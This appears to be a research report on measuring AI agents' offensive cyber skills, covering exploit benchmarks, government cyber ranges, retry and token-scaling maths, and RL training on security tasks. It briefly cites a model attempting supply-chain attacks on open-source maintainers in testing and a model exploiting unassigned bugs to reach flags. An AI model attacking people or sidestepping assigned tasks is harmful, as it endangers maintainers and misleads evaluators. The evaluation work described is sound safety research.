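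Maintainers patch bugs more slowly than agents find them. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity bugs to maintainers, who had patched 75. Many of the reports were recent, and a patch took two weeks on average, but some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they couldn't keep up.

Agents can also write patches, but checking a patch automatically is hard. Zhang and colleagues gave two off-the-shelf agents the bugs from the AI Cyber Challenge. They kept only patches that built correctly, passed the project's tests and stopped the original crash. Human reviewers still rejected 38% of one agent's patches and 46% of the other's. A common mistake was to suppress the crash without fixing its cause.

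### From a bug to an exploit

An attacker who has found a bug still has to build an exploit. The research group Epoch AI treats building exploits as a separate capability, and two benchmarks from May 2026 measure it by giving the model a known bug to exploit.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested language models on 41 vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each one, the model received the source code, a description of the bug and the patch that fixed it, and had 300 turns to get as far as it could. Automatic tests checked for up to 16 capabilities, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. The model could use these tests any number of times, which gave it far better intermediate feedback than a plain success or failure.

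Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 bugs to run its own code in at least one of three attempts per bug. None of the eight publicly available models did so under the same conditions, although GPT-5.5 succeeded on one bug when it used OpenAI's own coding tool. Mythos Preview's attempts cost an average of $204 each, or about $1,400 per exploited bug.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks from ordinary programs, V8 and the Linux kernel. The agent receives the source code and an input that triggers the bug, but normally not the patch. With a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off, Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks (17%) and GPT-5.5 solved 120 (13%). Success rates fell substantially with the defences on, but not to zero.

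Scores have since risen a great deal. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* gives these figures for that model and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, both without the safeguards that normally restrict them:

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | 78.5% | 100% |
| ExploitGym | 30.3% | 42.4% |
| ExploitBench rebuilt with flaws from June to August 2026 | 5.5% | 39.0% |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the May results. OpenAI ran ExploitGym without a time limit. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that OpenAI's ExploitBench score combines the capabilities the model demonstrated in five attempts per bug. The 100% therefore doesn't correspond to Mythos Preview's 18 out of 41. It also doesn't measure the ability to find bugs, because the benchmark supplies both the bug and the patch.

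### Do the models remember the answers?

In benchmarks of old public bugs, a model may have read about the bug, or even seen an exploit for it, during training. OpenAI itself warns that this may have inflated Astra's 100% score. Socket reports that in one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw and recalled a different, known one.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company rebuilt the benchmark with 20 serious, more recently disclosed V8 flaws because models might remember the original ones. Astra's score fell from 100% to 39.0%, but the drop doesn't measure how much it had remembered, because the scoring also changed. The rebuilt version gives credit only if the model runs its own code, while the original also gives credit for lesser capabilities. Some of the new flaws may not allow code execution, so a perfect score may be impossible.

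The comparison between models is more informative about whether Astra relied on memory. Sol scored 5.5%, partly because of the 300-turn limit, and 11.5% with fewer restrictions. Astra scored more than three times as high as that on flaws that had been public for at most about three months. If its skill were mostly memory, one would expect both models to score close to zero. Astra also found and used two previously unreported flaws during the test.

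Another test used smart contracts, which are programs that manage money on a blockchain. In *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) selected 12 attacks that became public after every tested model's training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts, with eight attempts at each. The sample is small, and smart contracts are much shorter than a browser's code, but the model can't have read about these attacks in training.

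ExploitGym shows why a test should also check how the model succeeded. Mythos Preview reached the hidden flag in 226 tasks, but in 69 it didn't use the assigned bug. It may have remembered another bug in the same program or found one itself, so Wang and colleagues left those 69 out of its score.

Previously unknown bugs are the strongest evidence that a model isn't simply recalling vulnerabilities it saw in training. Neither the 27-year-old flaw nor the 16-year-old one was in any training data as a known vulnerability. A model may still have recognised a familiar type of mistake, as an experienced human reviewer would, but that general knowledge also applies to new programs.

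### Real targets, with and without source code

Irregular, a security company that worked with OpenAI, tested Astra on current software and hardware in September 2026. Its FrontierCyber suite gives the model an objective, such as running code on a database server, but plants no bug and lays out no route. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports these success rates:

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
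|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges and Sol solved 34. Below the elite level, the difficulty labels didn't predict the results very well. Sol did about equally well on all three of these levels, and Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones. People's expectations about what is hard for a model may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do.

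On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete, multi-stage attacks, the average success rate rose from 27% to 59%. Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On evasion tasks, it scored about the same as Sol (52% versus 51%).

Irregular concluded that Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. OpenAI reports that in tests led by experts, Astra broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account. Both findings can be true because the targets and testing arrangements differed, but Irregular's result doesn't establish a firm limit on Astra's abilities.

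The tests also differ in how much they reveal about the target:

| Test | What the model starts with |
|---|---|
| AI Cyber Challenge | Source code, fuzzing harnesses and often a recent code change |
| Mythos Preview's bug searches | Source code and a running copy |
| ExploitBench | Source code, a known bug and its patch |
| ExploitGym | Source code, a known bug and an input that triggers it |
| FrontierCyber | A real product and an objective |

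Most of these results depend heavily on the source code. Without it, an agent has only the compiled program, which consists of machine instructions without the programmer's names and comments. People can slowly work backwards from the instructions to what the program does. SRE-Bench tests models on this task, and OpenAI reports that Astra solved 88.0% of the benchmark's problems on the first attempt, compared with 55.9% for Sol. In one FrontierCyber challenge, Astra analyzed the software of an up-to-date mobile device this way and found another flaw that causes no crash, which let an app with permission only to read text messages change or delete them.

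Missing source code is therefore much less of an obstacle than it used to be, if the attacker has a copy of the program. Someone attacking a company's private web service usually has no copy, so their agent has to rely on sending queries and reading the replies.

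## How far do language-model agents get through a network?

An exploit usually gives an attacker access to one machine, and seldom the one they want. They then have to explore the network, find a way onto another machine, and repeat this until they reach their target, such as the server that holds the customer records. An agent may be good at each of these steps and still rarely reach the target.

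The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the stages of an attack separately from the whole attack. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. Each of those tasks covers only one skill, so AISI built cyber ranges to test whole attacks.

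### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a small company network, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it.

In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range. It did so in three of ten attempts, each with a budget of 100 million tokens, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

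Mythos Preview couldn't finish a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an attack on the computers that run industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the range's ordinary IT systems, so we can infer little from this result about its skill with industrial equipment.

A month later, AISI tested a version of Mythos Preview saved later in the model's development. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this version finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower in three of ten. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

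The newer checkpoint's improvement on The Last Ones could be luck, because each checkpoint had only ten attempts. If the two were equally good and nine of their 20 attempts succeeded, the newer one would still get six or more of those nine successes almost one time in five. The Cooling Tower result makes luck a less likely explanation.

Both ranges were also fairly easy targets. The agent started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and the agent faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. In April, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once it had access, but couldn't tell from the test whether it would succeed against well-defended ones.

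### Why long chains fail

Suppose an attack has *n* steps, the agent gets one try at each, and each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance of completing the attack is then

*p*^*n*.

An agent that succeeds at 95% of steps would complete a 32-step attack about 19% of the time (0.95^32).

The sum changes completely if the agent can try again. With up to *k* tries per step, the chance of getting past a step is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance of completing the attack is

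[1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*]^*n*.

An agent that succeeds on 95% of its tries has a 19% chance of completing all 32 steps if it gets one try per step. With two tries per step, it fails a step only when both tries fail, or once in 400 times, and its chance of completing all 32 steps rises to 92%.

| Success per try | One try per step | Two tries | Three tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.08% | 27% | 77% |
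| 90% | 3% | 72% | 97% |
| 95% | 19% | 92% | 99.6% |
| 99% | 72% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |

An undefended network suits this kind of persistence. An agent that controls three machines and fails to reach a fourth still controls the three, so it can try something else from those machines.

But retrying helps only if the agent notices that the step failed, still has its access, and has a real chance of succeeding on the next try. A defender who saw the failed attempt might lock the account, for example. Suppose one step in 100 is beyond the agent because it lacks some knowledge and will make the same mistake every time. However often it retries, its chance of completing 32 steps can't exceed 0.99^32, or about 72%.

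The formula also shows why results on a range can improve abruptly: a model's completion rate can double without any dramatic change in its skill at individual steps. If all 32 steps of The Last Ones were equally hard, a model would need to eventually get past each step about 96.3% of the time to finish three attempts in ten, and about 98.4% of the time to finish six in ten. The steps surely aren't equally hard, so these figures are only illustrative.

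### Three machines in a row

Two ranges are a small sample, and a quirk in either could help or hurt a particular model. Building more by hand is slow. Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RangeFactory*, automated the work with language-model agents, in three stages:

1. Agents attack 239 pieces of software with known vulnerabilities, one at a time, and record what access each attack needs and what access it gives.
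2. Software links three of them into a chain, with each on a separate machine. It checks that each attack gives the access that the next one needs. For example, an attack that only lets someone read files can't lead to one that requires running commands.
3. An agent with notes on all three attacks tries to complete the chain. If it fails, even after some retries, the range is thrown out.

Of 1,840 candidates, 1,148 survived. They contain 287 different chains, each placed in four networks of different sizes.

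Jiang and colleagues then tested four models without the notes. Each model had one attempt per range, limited to 300 turns and one hour. In the main test, each model received a map of the network, the known vulnerability on each target and any passwords it needed.

| Model | Took the first machine | Took all three | Failed after taking the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 73.8% | 55.7% | 24.5% |
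| GLM-5.2 | 62.8% | 41.2% | 34.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 57.8% | 36.2% | 37.4% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 44.3% | 23.5% | 47.0% |

The last column includes only attempts that took over the first machine. Between a quarter and a half of these never finished the path. Jiang and colleagues call this a "sustained-compromise gap".

These results don't really show that agents do worse as an attack gets longer. Kimi-K3 took the first machine in 73.8% of attempts and the second in 64.2%, so it got from the first to the second about 87% of the time. It also got from the second to the third about 87% of the time. If it had taken each machine with an independent probability of 73.8%, it would have finished only 40% of the ranges, instead of 55.7%. The other three models also did better, on average, on the later machines than on the first.

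The later figures count only attempts that got past the first machine, which are more likely to be on ranges that suit the agent, so they don't show that the later machines were easier. Jiang and colleagues didn't start agents from the same foothold, which they point out would be necessary to separate the difficulty of the later attacks from the difficulty of keeping track of a long one. Until someone does, the gap looks like what one would expect from multiplying the success rates of a few imperfect steps.

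GPT-5.6-Luna's low score also partly reflects how soon it stopped. Its median attempt lasted about 27 minutes, compared with about 45 to 49 for the others. Refusing to attack also counted as a failure.

Information mattered much more than network size. When Kimi-K3 received only the address of the first machine and the objective, it finished 15.4% of the ranges. Adding a map of the network raised this to 20.1%, and adding the vulnerabilities and passwords raised it to 55.7%. A real attacker would usually have to discover this information. But the vulnerabilities were public, so naming them may also have helped the model use attacks described in its training data.

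Kimi-K3's success rate fell only from 60.8% to 50.2% when the number of visible machines rose from about seven to about 50, but its median number of tool calls (actions such as running a command) rose from 104 to 177. The extra machines were distractions that didn't lengthen the attack path, and they mostly slowed the agent down.

The building process also gives some direct evidence about retries. In a sample of 200 candidate ranges, 77 attacks failed because of how the agent carried them out. Giving the agent another 100 turns rescued 14 of them. When a second agent first worked out where the attack had gone wrong, the same number of extra turns rescued 31, more than twice as many but still fewer than half of the 77. The simple formula assumes that retries are independent draws, which real retries clearly are not.

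Because the four versions of a chain are so similar, Jiang and colleagues treat them as one observation, which gives each model's overall score a margin of error of up to eight percentage points. They don't consider the models' ranking secure. The ranges are all straight chains of Linux software, with no cloud accounts or Windows domains (the systems that manage logins in many offices). Each one had to be solvable by a particular model with notes, so the hardest chains may be missing.

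### Zero Energy

The one-hour limit left the agents in *RangeFactory* little time to recover from mistakes. AISI gave its agents far longer on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, and published the results on December 1, 2026.

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI took five months to design, build and secure it. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that the security firm SpecterOps helped build Zero Energy and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed its design. The builders also used threat modelling, working out in advance how an attacker might get in and what would stop them.

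The most important change in Zero Energy was that AISI didn't plant a route through the network, so there was no guarantee that one existed. The Last Ones contained weaknesses planted for a model to find, so a persistent agent could count on there being a way through. The simulator NASimJax gives RL programs a similar guarantee. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), AISI's technical report, describes the aim as testing whether models can discover and exploit an attack path by themselves in a network like Zero Energy.

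Two of the three models did so every time, as AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated fault in the test equipment cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes in 12 runs don't prove that it would always succeed, but a model with a true success rate of 78% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time.

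Both Astra models cost roughly $10 to $11 an hour, so the newer one was cheaper mainly because it finished sooner. Its fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Some news coverage compared those five hours with the five months people had spent building the range. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly objects that building a test is a different task from passing it. The relevant comparison would be with the time human attackers take on the same network.

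AISI also saw the models doing what it calls "original and experimental security research", which it hadn't seen in its ranges before. The models formed hypotheses about where the network might be weak, ran experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. This matters because an agent that only applies known techniques is limited to known weaknesses, and a well-run network has few of those. However, the description is AISI's judgement of the models' behaviour, and the success rates don't measure how much of each attack was original.

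### What made Zero Energy easier than a real company

AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results measure what the models can do. The public wouldn't get the same help from the released versions.

A mistake in the setup also gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than AISI had intended. They had no login credentials, but they effectively started with a foothold in the network. The experiment is therefore good evidence that they can move through a hardened network, but much weaker evidence that they can break into one from outside. AISI plans to test the two abilities separately in the next version.

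This mistake only slightly weakens the comparison with the earlier ranges, since agents on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also started inside the network. Zero Energy still had stronger security controls and no planted route. But the extra access may have allowed an attack path that the intended design would have blocked, and AISI can't say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones.

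The range had automated security controls but no people watching for attacks and responding to them. In terms of the retry formula, a failed attempt used up little except time, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median run lasted 15 hours. The network was also smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users. As Thesis9 notes, this gave the models less to navigate but also fewer ways in. For example, there were no employees to trick into revealing a password. The models also had no internet access.

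GPT-6 Astra solved Zero Energy on every attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol never did, though AISI says it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting. In September, Sol had averaged 94% on Irregular's individual network-attack tasks and Astra 100%. It would have been hard to predict such different results from those scores. When models score close to 100% on short tasks, the remaining failures can make a very large difference over a long attack.

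AISI's result also seems at odds with Irregular's finding that GPT-6 Astra couldn't successfully attack fully hardened targets. This may be partly because Irregular's suite includes individual products, such as a database server, that specialists may have spent years securing. A company network contains many products and settings, and an attacker may need only one mistake among them. The models' head start on Zero Energy may also explain some of the difference.

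The NCSC took the result seriously, writing in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* that the progress of frontier models changes the risk calculation for every organisation. That seems reasonable, even with these reservations. In April, the best model finished a weakly defended network with a planted route three times in ten. In AISI's November test, GPT-6.2 Astra finished a better-defended network with no planted route every time.

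### Can one compare these agents with RL programs?

The best RL program in the *NASimJax* experiments solved about 72% of the test networks after training on dense 40-host networks, and GPT-6.2 Astra solved Zero Energy in 100% of its runs. These percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first is a share of test networks and the second is a share of runs on Zero Energy.

| | RL programs in NASimJax | Language-model agents on AISI's ranges |
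|---|---|---|
| Target | Many simulated networks, each with a guaranteed solution | Repeated runs on one network of working software |
| Actions | Up to 640 ready-made scans and attacks | Any command the agent can write |
| Knowledge at the start | None: the neural network begins with random numbers | Whatever the model learned from its training, including text about computer security |
| Practice | Up to a billion steps on similar simulated networks | General training, but no practice runs on the range |

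The 72% is an average over many networks, so it measures how well a program handles different networks. The 100% comes from 12 runs of one attack problem. GPT-6.2 Astra might fail every time on another company's network, and 12 more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't show that. *RangeFactory* is closer to the RL experiments in this respect because it tests agents on hundreds of chains. But its agents had to take over three particular machines, while the RL programs had to gain the required access on every sensitive host.

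The simulator made the RL programs' task easier in some ways, but they had to learn everything about networks from scratch. Once trained, though, a small RL program is far cheaper to run, so it might still be the sensible choice for a company that wants to check the same kind of network every night.

An RL program with a fixed list of actions can learn to choose among them extremely well, but it can't carry out an attack that isn't on the list. The Astra models, by contrast, wrote their own tools on Zero Energy. This difference doesn't depend on the scoring.

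## How much of the agents' success is search and how much is prior knowledge?

GPT-6.2 Astra already knew a great deal about computer security when it attacked Zero Energy, but it also typically spent about 15 hours trying things out. Its success has three possible sources. The first is pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous collection. The second is reinforcement learning (RL), which developers then use to train the model on tasks with checkable answers, such as programming exercises. The third is the search the model does while it works on a task.

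Researchers can't neatly divide the credit for the agents' success among pretraining, RL and search, because each makes the others more useful. A week with a program's source code, for example, helps an expert far more than someone who can't read code. But researchers can measure the effect of search by giving the same model different token budgets, and the effect of RL by comparing a model before and after RL training. The effect of pretraining is harder to isolate, because retraining a large model without any text about security would be very expensive.

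The evidence on pretraining is indirect. *CyberGym-E2E* (2026), a benchmark built from real software, compared tasks from before and after the models' training data cutoff. It found no statistically significant difference in success rates, so the models probably weren't relying much on memorised answers. But the comparison doesn't measure how much their general knowledge of similar bugs helped.

Giving agents hints is a better way to measure how much knowledge helps. In *Mastermind*, Du, Luu and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program's source code and a description of a known bug, and asked for an input that triggers it. With 15 minutes per task, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded 23.5% of the time without a plan and 39.5% of the time with a short plan from a model that had seen the fix. The extra 16 percentage points came from knowing what to try, because the plan didn't make the agent any better at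 issuing commands. A plan written without knowledge of the fix raised the success rate only to 24.0%.

### How success grows with the token budget

In July 2026, AISI's *More compute, more capability* reported that success on AISI's narrow cyber tasks, which each cover a single skill, rose steadily as models were given far more tokens than usual. The models solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had 10 million tokens or more, and some of these took up to 50 million. No model finished the cyber range The Last Ones with a budget below 30 million tokens.

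An earlier study with Irregular, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that every doubling of the budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points. In other words,

success rate ≈ *a* + *b* × log₂(token budget),

where *b* is the gain from each doubling. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, or 5.4 points for each. At the same rate, the model would need about 660 million tokens to reach 50%. The rule can't hold indefinitely, of course, because no model can succeed more than 100% of the time.

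This pattern probably arises because tasks differ enormously in how many tokens they need, so each doubling of the token budget lets agents solve another portion of them. Fuzzing has diminishing returns for a similar reason.

Even with a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI paid only about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. But beyond some point, extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake, so as the limit increases, the average cost per success first falls and then rises.

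AISI also compared the tokens a task needs with the time it would take a skilled human. It used the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 cyber tasks and 211 software tasks, and found a power law:

tokens needed ∝ (human time)^α, with α between about 0.7 and 1.0.

A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs about five to ten times as many tokens. AISI's rule of thumb is steeper, going from thousands of tokens for a one-minute task to millions for a one-hour task. Taken literally, that is a thousand times as many tokens for 60 times as much human work, so the rule is only a rough guide.

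The power law suggests that the agents aren't searching blindly. Doubling the length of a password squares the number of possibilities, but doubling the length of a task at most about doubles the number of tokens the agents need. We would expect this if the agents solve a long task in pieces and check each piece before starting the next, as in the byte-by-byte search for a four-byte value. However, the data include only tasks that at least one agent solved. Every agent would probably have failed a long task that required blind search, so such tasks would be missing from the data.

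Newer models gain more from a larger token budget. Before November 2025, many models levelled off quickly because they lost track of their work or couldn't recover from mistakes. Later models made good use of 10 to 50 times as many tokens as typical tests allowed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), the technical paper behind AISI's July study, reports that newer models solved more of the cyber tasks, solved them more reliably, and used fewer tokens on the tasks they could solve. But according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the task set.

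A large token budget can't make up for a lack of ability. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) tested models on Cybench, a set of capture-the-flag tasks. One model reached its token limit on about 81% of the tasks it failed, but a much larger budget made almost no difference.

### Where the agent can check its own work

AISI found that extra computation helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an exploit, and helps little where feedback is weak or absent.

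Cyber tasks contrast most clearly with HealthBench, a test in which models answer medical questions and are graded against criteria written by doctors. On HealthBench, every model levelled off within the usual budget of 16,000 tokens, and raising it to 10 million added only about 0.3 points. On AISI's narrow cyber tasks, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens. An agent that tries a stolen password finds out within seconds whether it works, whereas a model giving medical advice has no comparable way to check its advice.

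These tests differ in many other ways, so the contrast alone doesn't prove that feedback is the reason. McFadyen and colleagues also ran a more controlled experiment on five tests outside cybersecurity, in which the models could submit answers repeatedly. In one version, the models received a message saying whether each answer was correct (or, on HealthBench, its score). In the other, they received only confirmation that the answer had been saved.

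On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, answering repeatedly raised scores by 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, which tests programming, the gains were 16.0 points with feedback and 12.7 without. Feedback made no statistically clear difference on the other three tests. In one of these, TerminalBench, agents carry out tasks by typing commands and can often test their own work, so feedback may add little. This can't explain the HealthBench result, because the models had no good way to check their answers there and feedback still didn't clearly help.

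The experiment therefore only partly supports AISI's finding, and it included no security tasks. But *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) found a similar contrast within security. Agents that spent more solved more of the Cybench tasks but did not do meaningfully better on a test of defensive investigation. This may be because someone trying to capture a flag knows when they have it, whereas someone investigating an incident may not know whether their explanation is right.

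This matters a lot for the sceptical argument, because attack problems have no gradient but many have an excellent verifier, which seems to be what a knowledgeable searcher needs most.

### One long attempt or many short ones

An agent with a budget of 100 million tokens could make one long attempt or ten attempts of 10 million each. In a long attempt, it can build on what it has learned. Starting over discards that information, along with any bad idea the agent was stuck on. Splitting the budget into ten would not work on The Last Ones, since no model has finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

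Separate attempts can work very well for shorter tasks. If each attempt at a whole task independently succeeds with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, the same formula as for retrying a single step. An agent that succeeds in only 5% of attempts would therefore have about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95^50) of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts.

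The formula also shows why it makes little sense to ask what percentage of success is due to search. Knowledge and training mostly determine *p*, the budget determines *k*, and the effect of each depends on the other. If *p* were 0.1% instead of 5%, the same 50 attempts would have only about a 5% chance of producing at least one success. If the agent were blindly guessing a four-byte value, all 50 attempts would almost certainly fail.

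As with retries on a network, repeated attempts often do worse than the formula predicts, because failures are correlated. The following hypothetical agents all succeed in 5% of single attempts:

| Chance of success per attempt | Tasks solved within 50 attempts |
|---|---|
| 5% on every task | 92% |
| 10% on half of the tasks, 0% on the rest | 50% |
| 100% on one task in 20, 0% on the rest | 5% |

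Du and colleagues measured this effect with GPT-5.5 on 200 tasks. The model solved 23.5% of them in one attempt and 63% in eight. Eight attempts would have solved 88% if every task had been equally hard and the attempts independent. On one program, all eight attempts were small variations on the same idea.

GPT-5.5 did better when each new attempt started with a summary of earlier failures, solving 77% of the tasks within eight attempts. It used 753 attempts in total, compared with 1,600 when the attempts were independent, though that comparison is a little unfair because only the agent with summaries stopped once it had solved a task.

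The formula also fails without a verifier. Someone who has to pick one of the 50 results at random is back to a 5% chance. McFadyen and colleagues found a milder version of this problem in their experiment without feedback. They normally gave a model credit for its best answer, even if it later switched to another. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most tests. The drop was largest on HealthBench, where models often found a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

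They also compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens. If one correct answer out of ten was enough, splitting the budget raised the average score from 50% to 78% on HealthBench and from 42% to 61% on Humanity's Last Exam. It helped much less on tasks where the agent uses tools, such as TerminalBench, where the score rose from 66% to 72%. Newer models gained less from splitting. On a mathematics test, the three newest models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one, but that test had only 12 problems.

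Published scores often mix search with prior knowledge. *CT0* (2026) notes that OpenAI has reported capture-the-flag results that count a task as solved if one of 12 attempts succeeds, and that these are not fairly comparable with single-attempt results. A model with a 30% chance of solving each task on any attempt would score about 99% if allowed 12 independent attempts.

### Training language models on security tasks

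RL can raise *p* itself. In GRPO, a popular method, the model attempts the same task several times, and the training program compares each attempt's score with the group's average. Suppose four of 16 attempts succeed, with a success worth 1 point and a failure worth 0. The average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The training then makes the choices in the successful attempts more likely and the choices in the failed ones less likely.

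If all 16 attempts fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. Pretraining is therefore essential, because it gives the model a reasonable chance of occasional success. A model with a 5% chance per attempt succeeds at least once in 16 tries about 56% of the time. A model that starts with random weights would almost never succeed on a hard task. This helps explain why the small RL programs in NASimJax needed up to a billion steps of practice on much simpler problems.

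The training also needs many tasks and a reliable verifier. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report by the Chinese company Xiaomi on its language models, explains that OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed bugs. Ordinary fuzzing found these bugs over years, and they now serve as practice tasks for language models. In each task, the model has to find an input that triggers a particular bug, and software checks whether the program crashed in the right way and place.

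*Pentest-R1* (2025), an early attempt, used RL to train a small model to carry out penetration tests. The model solved only 15.0% of the Cybench tasks without guidance, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a much more general model.

Xiaomi's experiment with a 9-billion-parameter model separates the effects of the training stages more clearly. The original model scored 5.7% on an in-house test of triggering known bugs. After training on text written by Xiaomi's larger models, including examples of security work, it scored 31.3%. RL on about 1,000 security tasks then raised the score to 47.0%. Imitating the larger models therefore added more than RL did, although that stage also covered other subjects. The test tasks were of the same kind as the training tasks, so the result doesn't show whether the model got better at other kinds of attack.

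Du and colleagues trained only a planner, a separate model that suggests what the agent should try next. They first trained it on examples of plans that took earlier failures into account, then used RL on 260 tasks, with partial credit for progress. They tested it on 200 other tasks from the same benchmark. For GPT-5.4 mini, they published all four combinations of training and notes:

| | Without notes on earlier failures | With notes |
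|---|---|---|
| No planner | 42.5% | 53.0% |
| Trained planner | 45.5% | 60.0% |

This is probably the most direct comparison of training and search on security tasks in this report. Notes alone added 10.5 points, the trained planner alone added 3.0, and together they added 17.5, more than the sum of the two. Each figure has a margin of error of about seven points, so the 3.0 could easily be luck. But the pattern would fit with training having taught the planner how to use the results of a search.

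The planner also helped GPT-5.5 and GLM 5.1, neither of which was used to train it. GPT-5.5's success rate was 84.5% with the trained planner and 72.5% with an untrained one. However, GPT-5.5 reached 77% with notes and no planner, so the practical benefit of the trained planner was 7.5 points rather than 12.

Training on security can also improve other skills. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes a small model for security analysts. RL raised the model's scores by 5.8 and 9.7 points on two tests of knowledge about threats, and by 36.1 and 45.1 points on two general reasoning tests, which the RL tasks didn't explicitly cover.

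### Is cyber skill a by-product of general progress?

AISI thinks cyber skill is increasingly a by-product of better autonomy, reasoning and coding, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. Anthropic likewise says it didn't explicitly train Mythos Preview for its security skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that the model broadly outperformed its two-month-old predecessor, so the improvement wasn't confined to security.

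This view is quite plausible, because an agent that can understand unfamiliar code, debug it and keep track of a long task already has most of the skills it needs to find a vulnerability. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, which come from different companies, also did about equally well on AISI's expert-level tasks. But that similarity is weak evidence, because two companies that both trained their models on security tasks might get similar scores too. Outsiders can't check what a company's training data contained. Even if Anthropic used no security tasks, the skill may have come from RL on programming, so "by-product" doesn't mean that pretraining alone was enough.

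The evidence for specialised training comes mostly from Xiaomi, which publishes more about its methods. Security tasks made up 4% of the RL tasks for its large MiMo-V2.6 models. The scores of the Pro version rose a great deal from the previous generation:

| Test | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (triggering known bugs) | 40.0 | 94.0 |
| ExploitGym (building exploits) | 0.2 | 17.8 |
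| DeepSWE (long programming tasks) | 19.0 | 71.9 |
| AutomationBench (office work across several applications) | 16.0 | 53.1 |

CyberGym closely resembles the tasks that the model practised on. ExploitGym requires more than those tasks did, so the increase there suggests that the skill carried over to a new kind of task. But programming and office work also improved greatly, and the two generations differed in much more than the security tasks. The table would look much the same if general progress had caused most of the gains.

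The two explanations are compatible. General progress may account for most of the cyber skill of the strongest models, while specialised training gives smaller ones a large boost at low cost. Xiaomi spent $2.6 million on RL for the Pro model. If every task had cost the same, the security tasks would have cost about $100,000. Developers therefore can't count on preventing cyber skills by leaving out security tasks, and they don't need a huge budget to include them.

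To measure how much specialised training adds, someone would have to train two copies of the same model with the same amount of computation, one with security tasks and one without. Xiaomi came close by training separate copies of its 9-billion-parameter model on programming, security, office work and web design. But it published each copy's scores only for tests in that copy's field, so outsiders can't tell how much training on programming alone improved the model's security skills.

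## Do the results hold against active defenders and on live systems?

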